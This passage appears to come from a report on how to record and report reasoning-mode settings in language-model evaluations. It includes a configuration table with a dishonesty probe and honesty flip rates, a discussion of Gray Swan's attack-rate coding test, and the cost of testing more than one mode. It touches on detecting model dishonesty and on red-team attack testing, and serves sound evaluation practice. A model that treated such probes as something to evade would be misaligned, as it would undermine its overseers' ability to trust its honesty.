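| Truncation | Limit 32,768 tokens. No outputs cut off | Unfinished answers distorted the score |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, one answer per question, same in both modes | A different temperature caused the gap |
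| Earlier traces | None, because each test has a single turn | Old reasoning influenced a later answer |
| Prefill | Main test: only the empty trace. Follow-up: "I should check what I know", written by the tester, at the start of the trace | The result depends on text the model would rarely write |
| Judge | Reads the answer only and doesn't know the mode | The judge penalised the trace |
| Probe | Layer 20, first token of the answer, separate threshold for each mode | A new position or a shifted score looked like dishonesty |
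| Results | Honest: 60% off, 66% on. Change: +6.0 points (95% interval 2.3 to 9.7). Flips: 60 towards honesty, 30 away | Similar averages hid changed answers |
| Repeat runs | Flip rate 8% with reasoning off, 12% with it on | Chance flips looked like an effect of reasoning |

A report should give the reasoning token counts along with the parameter, because the parameter shows only what the tester requested, not whether the model reasoned. In Gray Swan's case, an accurate entry for the parameter would have been "not set". Someone who remembered the old default might have seen no problem with that entry alone, but a token count above zero would have shown that the model had reasoned.

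Evaluation software can record much of the reasoning configuration. Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, logs the tester's reasoning settings and the reasoning tokens that the provider reports. The tester should still keep the raw requests, which can contain text that Inspect's transcript viewer hides.

With a closed model, some entries, such as the rendered template, will be impossible to fill in, and the tester should mark them "not available". It also helps to distinguish "none" from "not recorded", because a blank prefill field could mean either that there was no prefill or that nobody checked.

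The prefill field should also cover assistant replies planted in earlier turns. Otherwise, a report could list "no prefill" because the API rejects partial responses, even though the test used planted replies.

A system card with a hundred tables can't print the full thirteen-row record under each one. It could print the record once for each set of tests that share a configuration, with a line under each table such as "Thinking set explicitly; median reasoning tokens 1,240 on, 0 off; no outputs cut off; all answers from the named model." The rest can go into a downloadable file.

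### The cost of testing more than one mode

The record doesn't require testers to run every mode. A tester who runs only the deployed configuration can fill in every field for that configuration and write "not tested" for the others. Testing every mode of a model with five effort levels and an off switch would take six runs of every test, which could use up the whole budget for long agent tasks. The previous section covers when a claim needs a second mode.

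Testing a second mode also often takes less compute than testing the first. In the AIME24 comparison, testing Qwen3-8B with reasoning off as well as on would increase its output tokens by only about 36%. The increase would be smaller on tests with short answers.

Tests that repeat each item many times can sometimes cover a second mode without adding attempts. Gray Swan's coding test makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Splitting them into 100 attempts per mode would keep the total at 8,000, and the average attack rate would lose little precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 scenarios. But the tester could no longer compare the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts with earlier cards.

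If even that is too expensive, the tester can run the second mode on a random subset and report it as a rough check. At the flip rate in the honesty example, 100 questions would give a margin of error of about ±8 points. That would probably reveal a gap as large as Sonnet 5's 21 points but could easily miss the 6-point rise in honesty, so the tester should report the interval, not just that the modes agreed.
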